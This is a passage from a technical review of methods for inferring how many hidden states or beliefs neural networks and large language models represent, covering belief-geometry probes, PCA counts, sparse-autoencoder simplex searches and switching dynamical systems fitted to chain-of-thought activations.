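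None of these controls shows that a network has learned how the states follow one another. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a control that comes closer. A student network was trained on text steered by a variable with eight states, and a linear map recovered the beliefs about that variable. A second network saw the eight states just as often, but in text where one state did not constrain the next. Its R², the share of the variation in beliefs that the map explains, was only about 0.08 lower. After enough text from one state, any network that can recognize the state will hold nearly the right belief. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the transitions when states last a long time.

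### Beliefs that the next token does not reveal

Mess3 has a drawback as a test. Its matrices give

P(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state A)

and the same holds for the other two tokens. The next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network that gets them right has to compute the belief in some form, whether or not it represents anything about the more distant future. As Balcells and colleagues point out, no linear probe can tell the two apart in this process.

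Shai and colleagues trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has five generator states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. They measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of beliefs. The true distances between beliefs accounted for these measurements with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. This is better evidence than the Mess3 fractal that networks keep information about the whole future sequence.

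However, the regression found the beliefs only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. The last layer needs to keep only what affects the next token, so distinctions that matter later can disappear before that layer. An analyst who examined only the last layer would have underestimated the number of states. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer that another researcher built by hand, which solves this task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training thus tends to produce linear belief geometry, but its absence would not prove that a network ignores the states.

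### The best fit may use the wrong directions

A low regression error can also come from directions that have no effect on the network's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) reanalyzed the Mess3 transformer trained by Shai and colleagues. They fitted one map by ordinary regression and another by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They shifted the activations along each map's directions to represent a different belief and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. For comparison, they searched directly for the plane in which such interventions work best.

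| How they found the plane | Error in recovering beliefs | Error in predictions after intervention | Variance of activations in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

Ordinary regression recovered the beliefs with about a fortieth of the ridge regression's error. However, it used a plane in which the activations hardly vary, and moving the activations within that plane barely affected the output. The plane was almost perpendicular to the one found by the direct search.

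The formula for the weight that a regression puts on a principal direction explains this:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the belief and the activations' position along that direction, σ² is the variance of that position, n is the number of samples, and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose a prominent direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5, and a faint one has 0.00000001 for both. Ordinary regression gives the faint direction the larger weight, 1 compared with 0.1. If λ/n is 0.001, the prominent direction's weight hardly changes and the faint direction's weight falls to 0.00001.

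The analysis already included every sequence of up to eight tokens, so more data would not have helped. The result does not refute the original finding, since ridge regression and the direct search both found a plane that holds the beliefs and controls the output. But it does mean that analysts should not choose among probes by regression error. Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several penalties and keeping the one whose interventions work best.

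### Processes with no finite HMM

The regression is more useful for counting states when it is used to compare two models of the same data. Riechers and colleagues did this for the Bloch Walk and the Moon process, which have three-dimensional linear models but no finite HMM. If networks could only learn finite lists of states, their activations should fit a finite approximation better than the linear models.

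The researchers trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, each with four layers of 64 units. They joined the activations from all four layers into vectors of 256 numbers and fitted two maps from these vectors, one to the three-dimensional state and one to the beliefs of an approximate HMM that records the last three tokens. They weighted each sequence by its probability and used cross-validation to decide how many low-variance directions to discard.

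The three-dimensional model fitted much better. Riechers and colleagues tested whether the maps preserved the relations between histories by comparing the angles between pairs of states before and after the fit, for transformers and for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with gated memory. The three-dimensional models gave an R² of at least 0.99 for both processes, while the approximations gave between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Networks with random weights fitted poorly, so the geometry came from training. On the Bloch Walk, the error for the three-dimensional model fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 rounds of training, while the fit to the approximation stayed poor.

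The processes' matrices show that some differences between histories don't affect the state. In the Bloch Walk, whose tokens are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a 1 exactly cancels a 0 just before it, and a 3 cancels a 2 in the same way. The histories "0, 1" and "2, 3" therefore lead to the same state, but a record of recent tokens distinguishes them. In the Moon process, the order of the b's and c's since the last reset doesn't affect the state. A network that fits the three-dimensional model has learned to ignore such differences, which is what the comparison tests.

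This is good evidence against one finite approximation, but it doesn't rule out others with fewer or differently arranged states. The tests also used short sequences, and within eight tokens the Moon process can reach at most 80 different state vectors. If a network gave each of these its own activation vector, a map from 256 numbers could fit many other arrangements of the 80 points. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the network groups the right histories together than that it places them on an exponential curve. The Bloch Walk is a stronger case because its tokens combine to produce many more states.

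### Five processes in one network

A regression can confirm that a network represents a belief without showing how many dimensions it uses to do so. In 2026, Shai and colleagues needed that number to tell whether a network had learned separate beliefs about their five independent processes, which would take 10 dimensions, or one joint belief, which would take 242. At each step, the network received only a single token, one of 432, that encoded the combination of all five processes' symbols.

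Regression recovered all five belief geometries from a four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional residual stream. But it would also have recovered them from a network with a joint belief, because a linear map can extract the belief about each part from the joint one. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary next most, and so on. They counted the components needed to account for 95% of the variance.

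An untrained network needed about 100 dimensions. During training the number fell below ten, then rose and settled at 11. The joint representation would have needed 135, fewer than its full 242 because many of its dimensions contribute little variance. The result clearly supports separate beliefs. It was similar for a network with 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint representation, and for sequences of 33 and 101 tokens instead of the usual eight.

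PCA counts the dimensions of the smallest flat space that holds the activations. A joint belief about independent parts also has only ten degrees of freedom, but the ten-dimensional surface it lies on curves through all 242 dimensions. A method that measured the surface's dimension would return ten for both representations, so it could not distinguish them.

To see whether each process had its own subspace, the researchers varied the symbols of one process at a time while holding the other four fixed. Explaining 95% of the variance required a total of 14 dimensions when the five sets of activations were analyzed separately and 12 when they were combined. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were exactly perpendicular, so the subspaces were close to perpendicular but not exactly so.

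A final experiment sometimes replaced the whole token with a random one, so that keeping separate beliefs would lose information. At every noise level, the network's activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near ten when there was little noise, but with more noise they later spread into additional dimensions and the network predicted better. Transformers therefore seem biased toward separate beliefs even when these are inadequate, at least early in training. This bias makes networks easier to interpret, but it also means that a low dimension doesn't prove that the process has independent parts.

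### What moves the number of components

Counting principal components is the only one of these measurements available for a network whose training process is unknown. Fitting beliefs requires knowing the true process, and varying one part at a time requires knowing what the parts are. But the component count depends on several choices unrelated to the process.

The variance threshold and the width of the network interact. Suppose ten directions encode beliefs and each has a variance of 1, while every other direction has the same small variance from unrelated information. The table shows how many components an analyst would count.

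| Width | Variance of each other direction | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 480 | 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 376 |
| 120 | 0.01 | 10 | 65 | 109 |
| 480 | 0.01 | 333 | 407 | 466 |

The beliefs are identical in every row. In the last row, each of the other directions holds little variance, but together they hold almost a third of it. Before relying on any threshold, an analyst should therefore plot the variance of each component and look for a sharp drop after the tenth, which would be visible in all four cases.

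Real networks differ in how sharp this drop is. When Shai and colleagues repeated the five-process experiment with simple recurrent networks, ten components held 95% of the variance at small widths, much as in the transformer. At larger widths, the variance tailed off smoothly. In LSTMs, the smooth tail appeared at smaller widths. All these networks contained linear maps to the five beliefs, so the smooth tail did not mean that the beliefs were missing.

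The result also depends on which layer is measured. In the same transformer, the embedding (the vectors that represent single tokens before any layer has processed them) had about 12 dimensions of appreciable size. That is the number needed to represent the symbols that the tokens encode, not the beliefs. A choice among three symbols takes two dimensions and a choice among four takes three, so the three copies of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk give 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. This is close to the correct number for the beliefs only by coincidence.

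An analyst also has to choose when in training to measure the network. Early in training, they would find about ten dimensions in the noisy-token network, however many it eventually used. Measuring several versions saved at different points in training shows whether the number has settled.

Even a reliable measurement of ten dimensions could come from one process with 11 states, five processes with three states each, or ten processes with two states each. The last case has 1,024 joint states. Telling these cases apart requires finding the separate subspace for each process, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that doing so without already knowing the component processes will need new tools.

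### Altered beliefs partway through the network

Bayesian updating goes one token at a time, since each new belief depends on the previous one, while attention works on all earlier positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked how a transformer reconciles the two. They trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream after the attention step and again after the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

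The first two principal components of the activations showed the true belief geometry after the MLP, but a different fractal after attention alone. Simplex, the research organization where Shai and Riechers work, stresses that these pictures come directly from PCA, without fitting the activations to the expected shape.

The intermediate shape follows from what an attention head can do. It adds up one vector for each earlier token, and each vector depends only on that token and its position. The closest it can come to the belief about the current state S is

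P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | xₛ) − P(S)]

where xₛ is the token at position s. Each token makes its own correction to the starting belief, regardless of the others. In Mess3, a correction shrinks by the factor 1 − 3x with every further step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15, a token's influence falls to 55% after one step and 30% after two. The attention weights that the network learned decayed at this rate.

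In one version of the process, x is 0.15 and a token matches its state 60% of the time. The table compares the two kinds of belief, calculated for runs of one repeated token.

| Length of run | True belief in the matching state | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Endless | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The sum overstates the evidence because it doesn't account for earlier tokens having already made the latest one more likely. The MLP then bends the intermediate fractal into the right shape. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the activations when tokens identified their states with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range. In the original Mess3 experiment, this probability was 0.85.

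PCA should give two dimensions both after attention and after the MLP, because the altered beliefs lie in a plane, as the true ones do. A linear regression on the true beliefs should fit less well after attention than after the MLP, because the MLP's correction is not linear. A poor fit in one layer can therefore mean that the network has the right states but has not finished computing its beliefs about them.

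The size of the network can also limit how much of the belief geometry appears. When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token is evidence for its own state at one distance and against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, and single-head transformers predicted worse and showed only part of the geometry. Adding a second head, whose vectors pointed the opposite way, restored the full geometry. An incomplete geometry may therefore reflect the architecture rather than the number of states in the process.

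### Predicting from a window of recent tokens

A network can predict well without computing a belief if recent tokens contain nearly all the relevant information. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, found a network that appears to work this way. They trained transformers of decreasing size on a three-state HMM with three tokens, and the smallest that did the task reliably had one layer, one attention head and 64 dimensions. Its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens, and a linear probe could recover the last eight tokens from the activations after attention.

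They then worked out the best linear rule for predicting the next token from those eight. Combining this rule with the probe gave output weights almost identical to those the network had learned. The match improved as they lengthened the window and leveled off at about six tokens. The network therefore seems to add up evidence from recent tokens without updating a belief from one step to the next.

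Dai and colleagues' findings largely agree with Piotrowski and colleagues' account of attention, since a sum of separate contributions that fade with distance is also a linear rule for recent tokens. The two accounts differ on whether the network then turns this sum into a true belief. Dai and colleagues compared the predictors partly by how often their top choice was correct. This measure is coarse because a slightly wrong belief usually favors the same token as the right one.

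The distinction affects the state count because a complete linear record of eight tokens, each with three possible values, varies in 16 dimensions however many states the process has. Depending on how much variance the older tokens contribute, PCA could find anywhere from two to 16 dimensions for this three-state process. A regression on the beliefs might still succeed, because a linear function of the recent tokens can approximate the beliefs.

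Dai and colleagues next studied pretrained language models, which had to infer the process from a long sequence in the prompt. They reduced the activations to their leading principal components before fitting a probe, so that the probe could use only prominent features. In Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, a probe on nine components recovered the beliefs about a three-state HMM well in the first few layers and in some of the last. A probe on 243 components recovered them nearly perfectly from the second layer onward. The layers that seem to contain the beliefs therefore depend on how many components the analyst keeps.

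They also tested whether the model uses what the probe finds. They ran the model on one sequence, replaced its activations at one position and layer with those from another sequence, and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly. For a four-state HMM that changed state slowly and emitted noisy tokens, the probe recovered the beliefs well in the first three layers. But replacing the entire activation vector in those layers did not redirect the prediction, possibly because later layers recomputed the beliefs from earlier positions. In later layers, changing only the part that the probe read was enough to redirect the prediction.

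For this HMM, the prediction based on the latest token alone was easy to recover from the activations, but changing it there had almost no effect. Changing it did have an effect for an HMM whose latest token nearly reveals the state. For both HMMs, changing the prediction of a linear rule based on the last few tokens had the strongest effect. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the right answer from a limited window of tokens and do not carry out exact Bayesian updating. The evidence doesn't fully separate these two explanations, because changing the true belief also redirected the predictions in later layers, and a good rule for recent tokens will give nearly the same answers as the belief.

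Probe results can mislead. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, a probe recovered the beliefs with a high R², but replacing the activations did not redirect the predictions at all.

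## Searching for states in large language models

Most experiments so far used data from a process the researchers had chosen, so they could check their findings against a correct answer. Nobody has such an answer for ordinary text. As *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* points out, results on HMM sequences show that transformers can hold beliefs, but not that they do so for the hidden variables of natural language. In a large language model, an analyst has to find out which variables the model tracks as well as how many values each one has.

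### Grouping the features of a sparse autoencoder

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's language model Gemma-2-9B for simplexes without specifying what their corners might stand for. The search starts from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector a as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

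Each direction d belongs to one feature, and f is the strength of that feature at the current token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most strengths at zero. Levinson used an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had trained on the residual stream at layer 20. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, about 68 of which are active at a typical token. Many of the features respond to something recognizable, such as dates or quoted speech.

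One feature can't represent a belief about three states, because such a belief needs two dimensions. Levinson therefore looked for groups of features whose directions lie near a common low-dimensional subspace. The method resembles k-means, but each group has a subspace instead of a center. It assigns every direction to the nearest subspace, refits each subspace to its directions, and repeats. The analyst chooses the number of groups. Levinson ran the method with 512 groups and with 768, which gives averages of 32 and 21 features per group.

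For each group, Levinson then summed only that group's terms, f times d, at every token where at least one of its features was active. These sums form a cloud of points that leaves out everything else in the residual stream.

### Fitting corners to the cloud

The next step describes every point x in the cloud as a weighted average of K extreme points:

x ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so they have the form of a belief over K states, and the extreme points v are the corners of a simplex. Levinson fitted them with AANet, a neural network that also allows a curved simplex.

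To choose K, Levinson tried every value from 2 to 7 and looked for an elbow, the point after which adding another corner reduces the error only slightly. Levinson did not count an elbow at K = 2, because a line segment looks the same as a single feature that varies in strength.

AANet can bend the simplex, so an elbow at K = 3 is better evidence for two dimensions than for three corners. A flexible enough network can deform a triangle into a square or a disc, so the square of beliefs about two independent two-state variables could produce the same elbow as the triangle of beliefs about one three-state variable.

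Levinson first tested the method on a small transformer trained on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks at once, the same kind of data that had revealed factored representations. The transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The method found a separate group of features for each of the five processes. A linear map from each group to the true beliefs had an R² of 0.31, 0.72 and 0.89 for the Mess3 processes and 0.55 and 0.58 for the Bloch Walks, with a mean of 0.61. The elbow was correctly at three for Mess3. The Bloch Walk's states form a disc, so no number of corners would be correct for it.

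The fitting used no information about the true beliefs, but these figures come from the best of many settings. Levinson tried 13 levels of sparsity in each of three layers. An analyst studying a language model doesn't have the true beliefs, so can't use them to find the best settings.

### Thirteen candidates in Gemma-2-9B

In Gemma-2-9B, Levinson selected 13 candidate groups of between 4 and 26 features. Eleven had an elbow at three corners and two had one at four. Eight came from the run with 512 groups and five from the run with 768. Both runs divided the same features, so two candidates may describe the same variable. For example, each run produced a candidate whose corners seemed to reflect grammatical person.

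As a null model, Levinson divided the features into random groups of the same sizes as the original ones. Only three of the random groups passed the geometric screening, which suggests that the 13 candidates reflect real structure in the autoencoder's directions. However, this structure need not encode beliefs, because features that respond to three different contexts can spread over a triangle even if the model never represents a mixture of those contexts. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* similarly distinguishes the geometry of beliefs about a variable from the arrangement of the variable's possible values.

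If the weights encode a mixture, they should predict the model's output better than any one feature in the group. Levinson took the 50 possible next tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and predicted each log-probability once from the weights and once from the best single feature. Levinson tested points near the corners and points in the interior separately. The interior points are more informative, because one feature may be enough to predict the output near a corner. The table shows the five candidates that passed at least one part of the test, along with the three null groups. The first number in each name is the number of groups in that run.

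| Group | Features | Tokens the weights predict better, near corners | Tokens the weights predict better, interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% |
| 768_310 (null) | 17 | 22% | 0% |
| 512_345 (null) | 47 | 6% | 0% |
| 512_138 (null) | 51 | 0% | 0% |

Levinson's text says that no null group passed, but the caption of the results table says one passed in the interior. The table's rows support the text.

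The p-values for the strongest results are below 10⁻¹⁵, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. When all 50 tokens favor the weights, the test gives a p-value of (1/2)⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, no matter how small the advantage is. It also treats the tokens as independent, although Levinson measured them at the same positions in the same text.

The comparison also favors the weights, because they use every feature in the group but are compared with only one. In 512_181, the weights raised the average R² in the interior from 0.160 to 0.235. Levinson acknowledges that this group may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of representing one belief. Comparing the weights with several features used together would be a stricter test. The test was also harder for the null groups to pass, because two of them had about twice as many features as the largest candidate, and so more chances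 for one feature to predict well.

### Steering toward a corner

Levinson also pushed the model's activations toward a chosen corner and checked whether the generated text changed to match that corner's meaning. To find these meanings, Levinson had one language model propose descriptions of the corners and another judge whether passages fitted them. Only eight of the 13 candidates had descriptions reliable enough to use.

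The steering scores, which measure how often the generated text matched the target corner, ranged from 0.118 to 0.419 for these eight candidates. The null groups scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358, so only one candidate beat all of them. Each score is the highest from nine combinations of strength and duration, which raises the scores of both candidates and null groups.

Group 768_596 had the highest score, and Levinson emphasizes that it is the only group to do well in both prediction and steering. But no other group could have done so, because the other four that passed the prediction test did not qualify for steering.

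The three corners of 768_596 seem to stand for the third, first and second person. The judge recognized text from the second-person corner only 7% of the time, although that corner had 78% of the near-corner samples. Steering succeeded only between the other two corners. This is evidence for a line with two ends, which the search had excluded. The meaning of those ends is also uncertain, because automated descriptions of their dominant features mention code and charitable donations. This suggests that the corners may separate topics instead of grammatical persons.

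Levinson presents the results as preliminary evidence of belief-like geometry in one layer of one model. The method does not identify transitions between states. To recover a state graph, an analyst would have to check how the weights change from one token to the next and whether the changes follow the rule for updating beliefs.

### Switching dynamical systems

Other researchers have looked for states that last much longer than a token. Before answering a question, a language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A switching dynamical system treats each sentence of this text as one time step and assumes that the activations follow one of K simple rules at a time:

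z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

Here z is the activation vector at the end of a sentence, reduced to fewer dimensions, and s is the current regime. Each regime has its own matrix A, offset b and noise level, and regimes switch with fixed probabilities, as in an HMM. The fitting procedure extends Baum–Welch, alternating between estimating the probability of each regime at each step and refitting the parameters.

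In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) collected about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps from eight language models. They kept the first 40 principal components, which held about half the variance. They also fitted a single linear rule to the whole vectors, and the remaining errors fell into several clusters. BIC and a similar criterion favored four. With four regimes, the model predicted the next vector with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.58 for one regime in the same 40 dimensions.

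Regimes clearly improve the prediction, but the evidence for exactly four is weaker. Carson and Reisizadeh say that the true pattern of clusters is more complex and that four is a practical approximation. Their corpus also combined several models and tasks, so some clusters could reflect differences between models or tasks instead of phases of reasoning. Each chain of thought had only about four steps, which gives little information about how long a regime lasts. On a second data set, of attempts to persuade models of false claims, they used three regimes. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B's solutions to math problems had an R² of 0.73 on that model and 0.48 on Mistral-7B, so the dynamics depend partly on the model.

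### Counting regimes before and after reasoning training

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary language models with versions trained further in step-by-step reasoning in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They reduced the dimension of the activations with a contrastive encoder rather than PCA. This encoder is a network trained to place neighboring sentences of one solution close together and other pairs far apart. They fitted switching systems with different numbers of regimes and used BIC to choose among them.

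The table gives the average effective number of regimes before and after reasoning training. GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP are sets of math problems, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | SVAMP | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4.8 → 4.4 | 3.0 → 5.2 | 5.4 → 4.4 | 5.2 → 4.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 3.4 → 4.8 | 2.0 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 4.2 | 2.0 → 7.0 |
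| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.6 → 6.6 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 2.4 → 7.4 | 3.0 → 6.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 5.6 → 6.0 | 3.5 → 4.3 | 5.6 → 5.8 | 6.3 → 6.4 |

Harrasse and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently select more regimes. That holds for most of the Qwen comparisons, but the Llama reasoning model had fewer on three of the four benchmarks.

They define the effective number as the exponential of the entropy of the regimes' shares of time. Three regimes with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would count as 2.8. But for the three smaller models, every average in the table is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be for whole numbers averaged over five runs. So the table probably shows how many regimes BIC selected, regardless of how evenly the model used them.

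The number of regimes also depends on the encoder. When Harrasse and colleagues replaced their contrastive encoder with PCA, they often found more regimes, each lasting for less time. They prefer the contrastive encoder because it predicts well and produces persistent regimes. This is a reasonable way to choose a description, but it makes the count depend on the expectation that regimes persist.

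The number of regimes BIC selects also depends on the amount of text. In 20 dimensions, a regime has 630 parameters for its rule and noise, so a fifth regime must raise the log-likelihood by 0.29 per sentence with 10,000 sentences, but only by 0.037 with 100,000. Reasoning models usually write longer solutions, so BIC could select more regimes for them just because they produce more sentences. The controls that Harrasse and colleagues describe do not equalize the number of sentences.

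They still found a difference when they fixed the number of regimes at five and compared only problems that both versions had solved. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a regime lasted 2.9 sentences on average before reasoning training and 8.7 after it. This is better evidence that reasoning training changes the dynamics than the counts are, because it does not depend on selecting a number of regimes.

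Harrasse and colleagues also suggest that a sudden drop in persistence as K increases may mean K is too large. Like an HMM, a switching system fits equally well with a duplicated regime, but it can then switch back and forth between the copies. Suppose the original regime occupies 40% of the time and lasts from one step to the next with probability 0.9. If each step within it picks a copy at random, the overall chance of staying in the same regime falls by 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. The copies can also be persistent, so a surplus regime doesn't always cause a drop.

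### Whether the regimes are distinct

As one control, Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each solution and refitted the model. In the original order, switching between regimes had improved R² over a single linear rule by 0.035 to 0.116 in the twelve cases they tabulate. After shuffling, switching made prediction worse in every case. In another control, they kept the fitted rules but swapped which rule belonged to which regime, and prediction became much worse.

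A process without any regimes can pass both tests. Suppose a quantity between 0 and 1 is squared at each step, and we record many such steps from starting points spread evenly over that range. One straight line through the pairs of current and next values explains 94% of the variance. Two lines, one for each half of the range, explain 99.6%, but only 6% if we swap them. The switching model improves the fit and the swap ruins it, although one smooth rule produced all the data. Shuffling the next values would also destroy the improvement, because it breaks the link between each value and the next.

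The controls therefore show that sentence order matters and that the fitted rules differ, but they do not show that the activations jump between separate modes. In all six comparisons between an original model and its reasoning version, regimes improved prediction more for the original, so having more regimes does not mean that the regimes explain more.

The contrastive encoder could have created some of the persistence, because its training places neighboring sentences close together. When Harrasse and colleagues instead trained it on random sentences from the same solution, the original models' regimes became less persistent in most cases. The reasoning models still had more persistent regimes than the original models in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, so this is a useful control for comparing them.

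### Transplanting the dynamics

To test whether the regimes affect reasoning, Harrasse and colleagues used a reasoning model's fitted dynamics to steer the original model. After every 20 tokens, they identified the nearest regime, found its most likely successor, and pushed the activations toward what the successor's rule predicts. They tested this on problems the original model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 60% of such GSM8K problems within eight new attempts, and the Llama model solved 46%.

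The original model scores zero on these problems only because Harrasse and colleagues selected problems it had failed. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time, and then has a 57% chance of solving it in eight more attempts without steering. A fair comparison would also give the unsteered model eight new attempts and test random pushes of the same size as the steering.

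The meaning of the push is also unclear. The reasoning models' regimes usually persist from one sentence to the next, so the most likely next regime is usually the current one. Most pushes would therefore strengthen the current regime's dynamics instead of moving the model to the next stage of a solution.

### Regimes and world-model states

Even if the regimes are real, their number may differ from the number of states in a world model. A regime is a rule for how activations change, whereas a state is a class of histories with the same future. Harrasse and colleagues found that regimes matched activities such as checking work or stating the final answer. In the smallest Qwen model, 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty fell into one regime. Two solutions to different problems, leading to different answers, can both be in that regime.

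The model's memory includes the vector z as well as the regime. Suppose there is only one regime, and its rule rotates z by a seventh of a turn at each step. The vector then cycles through seven positions. If each position leads to a different output, a predictor needs seven states even though there is only one regime. Conversely, a model might move from calculating to checking without changing the facts it represents about the problem.

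The regimes also describe text that the model is writing. The process then includes both the model and the text, as with an environment coupled to a controller, and may have different states from the process that produced the training data.

### Methods that leave the number open

Neither of these approaches uses the main methods that avoid fixing the number of states in advance. A limited search of arXiv found no work that fits an HDP-HMM to a language model's activations or reconstructs an ε-machine from them, though the search did not include CSSR by name. It returned applications to other data, such as Fox and colleagues' work on speaker diarization and Kimpson and O'Leary's on radio bursts.

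Both methods would be easier to apply to sentences than to tokens. An analyst could replace BIC with an HDP prior on the regimes, or run CSSR on the sequence of regimes, treating each regime as a symbol. CSSR would show whether the next regime depends on more than the current one, but its state count would depend on all the choices used to define the regimes.

### Text as a mixture of sources

Text also violates the assumption, made by most of these methods, that the data come from one source with fixed statistics. Documents in a training corpus differ in language, author and subject. At the start of each document, a good predictor has to infer what kind of source produced it.

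This can require infinitely many states even when the sources are trivial. Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, gives an example with two sources that each have one causal state. One always emits 1, and the other is a fair coin. Each sequence comes entirely from one of them, chosen with equal probability. A single 0 proves that the source is the coin. After k ones and no zeros, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(2ᵏ + 1) that it is the coin:

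| Symbols so far | Probability of the coin | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| one 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| two 1s | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| three 1s | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| ten 1s | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 |
| any sequence with a 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

(Crutchfield's paper prints 1/4 instead of 1/3 for the probability of the coin after one 1, but the conclusion is the same.) Every additional 1 leads to a new prediction and so to a new state. These states are all transient.

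The mixture is stationary, because its probabilities are the same wherever in a sequence we start. But it is not ergodic, so even an infinitely long sequence does not reveal all the statistics of the process. An analyst would find one state from a single long sequence, whichever source produced the sequence, but would find more from many sequences. The number would depend on how long a run of ones the analyst could distinguish.

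With this mixture, CSSR also could not determine after L ones whether a 0 occurred earlier in the sequence, but a transformer that has read the whole sequence can. Because CSSR removes transient states, it would discard those that describe how a predictor identifies its source.

An observer's beliefs become even more complicated when the mixture is somewhat larger. Crutchfield combines ten sources with one or two states each, 17 states in all, and the observer's beliefs form a fractal with uncountably many transient states. Language models predict text from many more than ten kinds of source, so a large or infinite number of states may come from uncertainty about which source produced the text rather than complexity within any one source.

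Text also changes over the course of a document. A solution to a math problem starts by restating the problem and ends with an answer, and some of the regimes that Harrasse and colleagues found are specific to the beginning or the end. Their theory assumes that a process can move between any two regimes and keeps returning to all of them. A regime that occurs only at the start of a solution violates this assumption and may reflect the position in the text instead of a recurring state.

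### What a search for a few states can miss

Many variables a language model could track have more than seven possible values. Suppose a variable has 20 equally common values, whose representations are the corners of a regular simplex in 19 dimensions. A flat fit with K corners can account for at most (K − 1)/19 of the variance, which is 5% for K = 2 and 32% for K = 7. Each added corner reduces the error by the same amount over the whole range, so there is no elbow, and a search that requires one would discard the variable.

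The minimum number of corners may matter too. Levinson's search required at least three, and 11 of the 13 candidates had exactly three. The results cannot include variables with only two values, such as whether a quotation is open.

The total number of states can also be far larger than the count for any one simplex. If a story has ten characters, each of whom may be in any of five rooms, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible arrangements. If a model stores a separate belief about each character, a search for small simplexes could find ten simplexes with five corners each. To calculate the total from these, an analyst would need to know that all ten had been found, that none was a duplicate, and that the characters moved independently. None of this is known for Levinson's 13 candidates, so multiplying their corners would not give the number of states in Gemma-2-9B.

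## Checking a recovered state count

An analyst can test a recovered set of states regardless of which method produced it. The order of the tests matters because each one catches an error that the earlier ones miss.

As a small example, consider a process that generates fair coin flips, except that a 0 always follows two ones in a row. Its three causal states correspond to the number of ones since the last 0, and an observer always knows the state from the second symbol onward.

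| State | Ones since the last 0 | Share of time | Chance of 1 | Chance of 1, 1 | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4/7 | 1/2 | 1/4 | A | B |
| B | 1 | 2/7 | 1/2 | 0 | A | C |
| C | 2 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 | A | never happens |

States A and B give the same probabilities for the next symbol, but they move to different states after a 1. A method that compares only next-symbol predictions therefore merges A and B into one state, M, and returns two states, M and C.

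### Sufficiency

A set of states is sufficient if, once the state is known, the activation vector does not improve predictions of future symbols. To test this, the analyst fits two predictors of the next few symbols, one using only the state label and the other using both the label and the activation vector, and compares them on held-out sequences. Hundreds of extra inputs can change a predictor's performance by chance, so it helps to repeat the comparison after shuffling the vectors among positions with the same label. The shuffled vectors carry no information beyond the label, so any difference that remains is noise.

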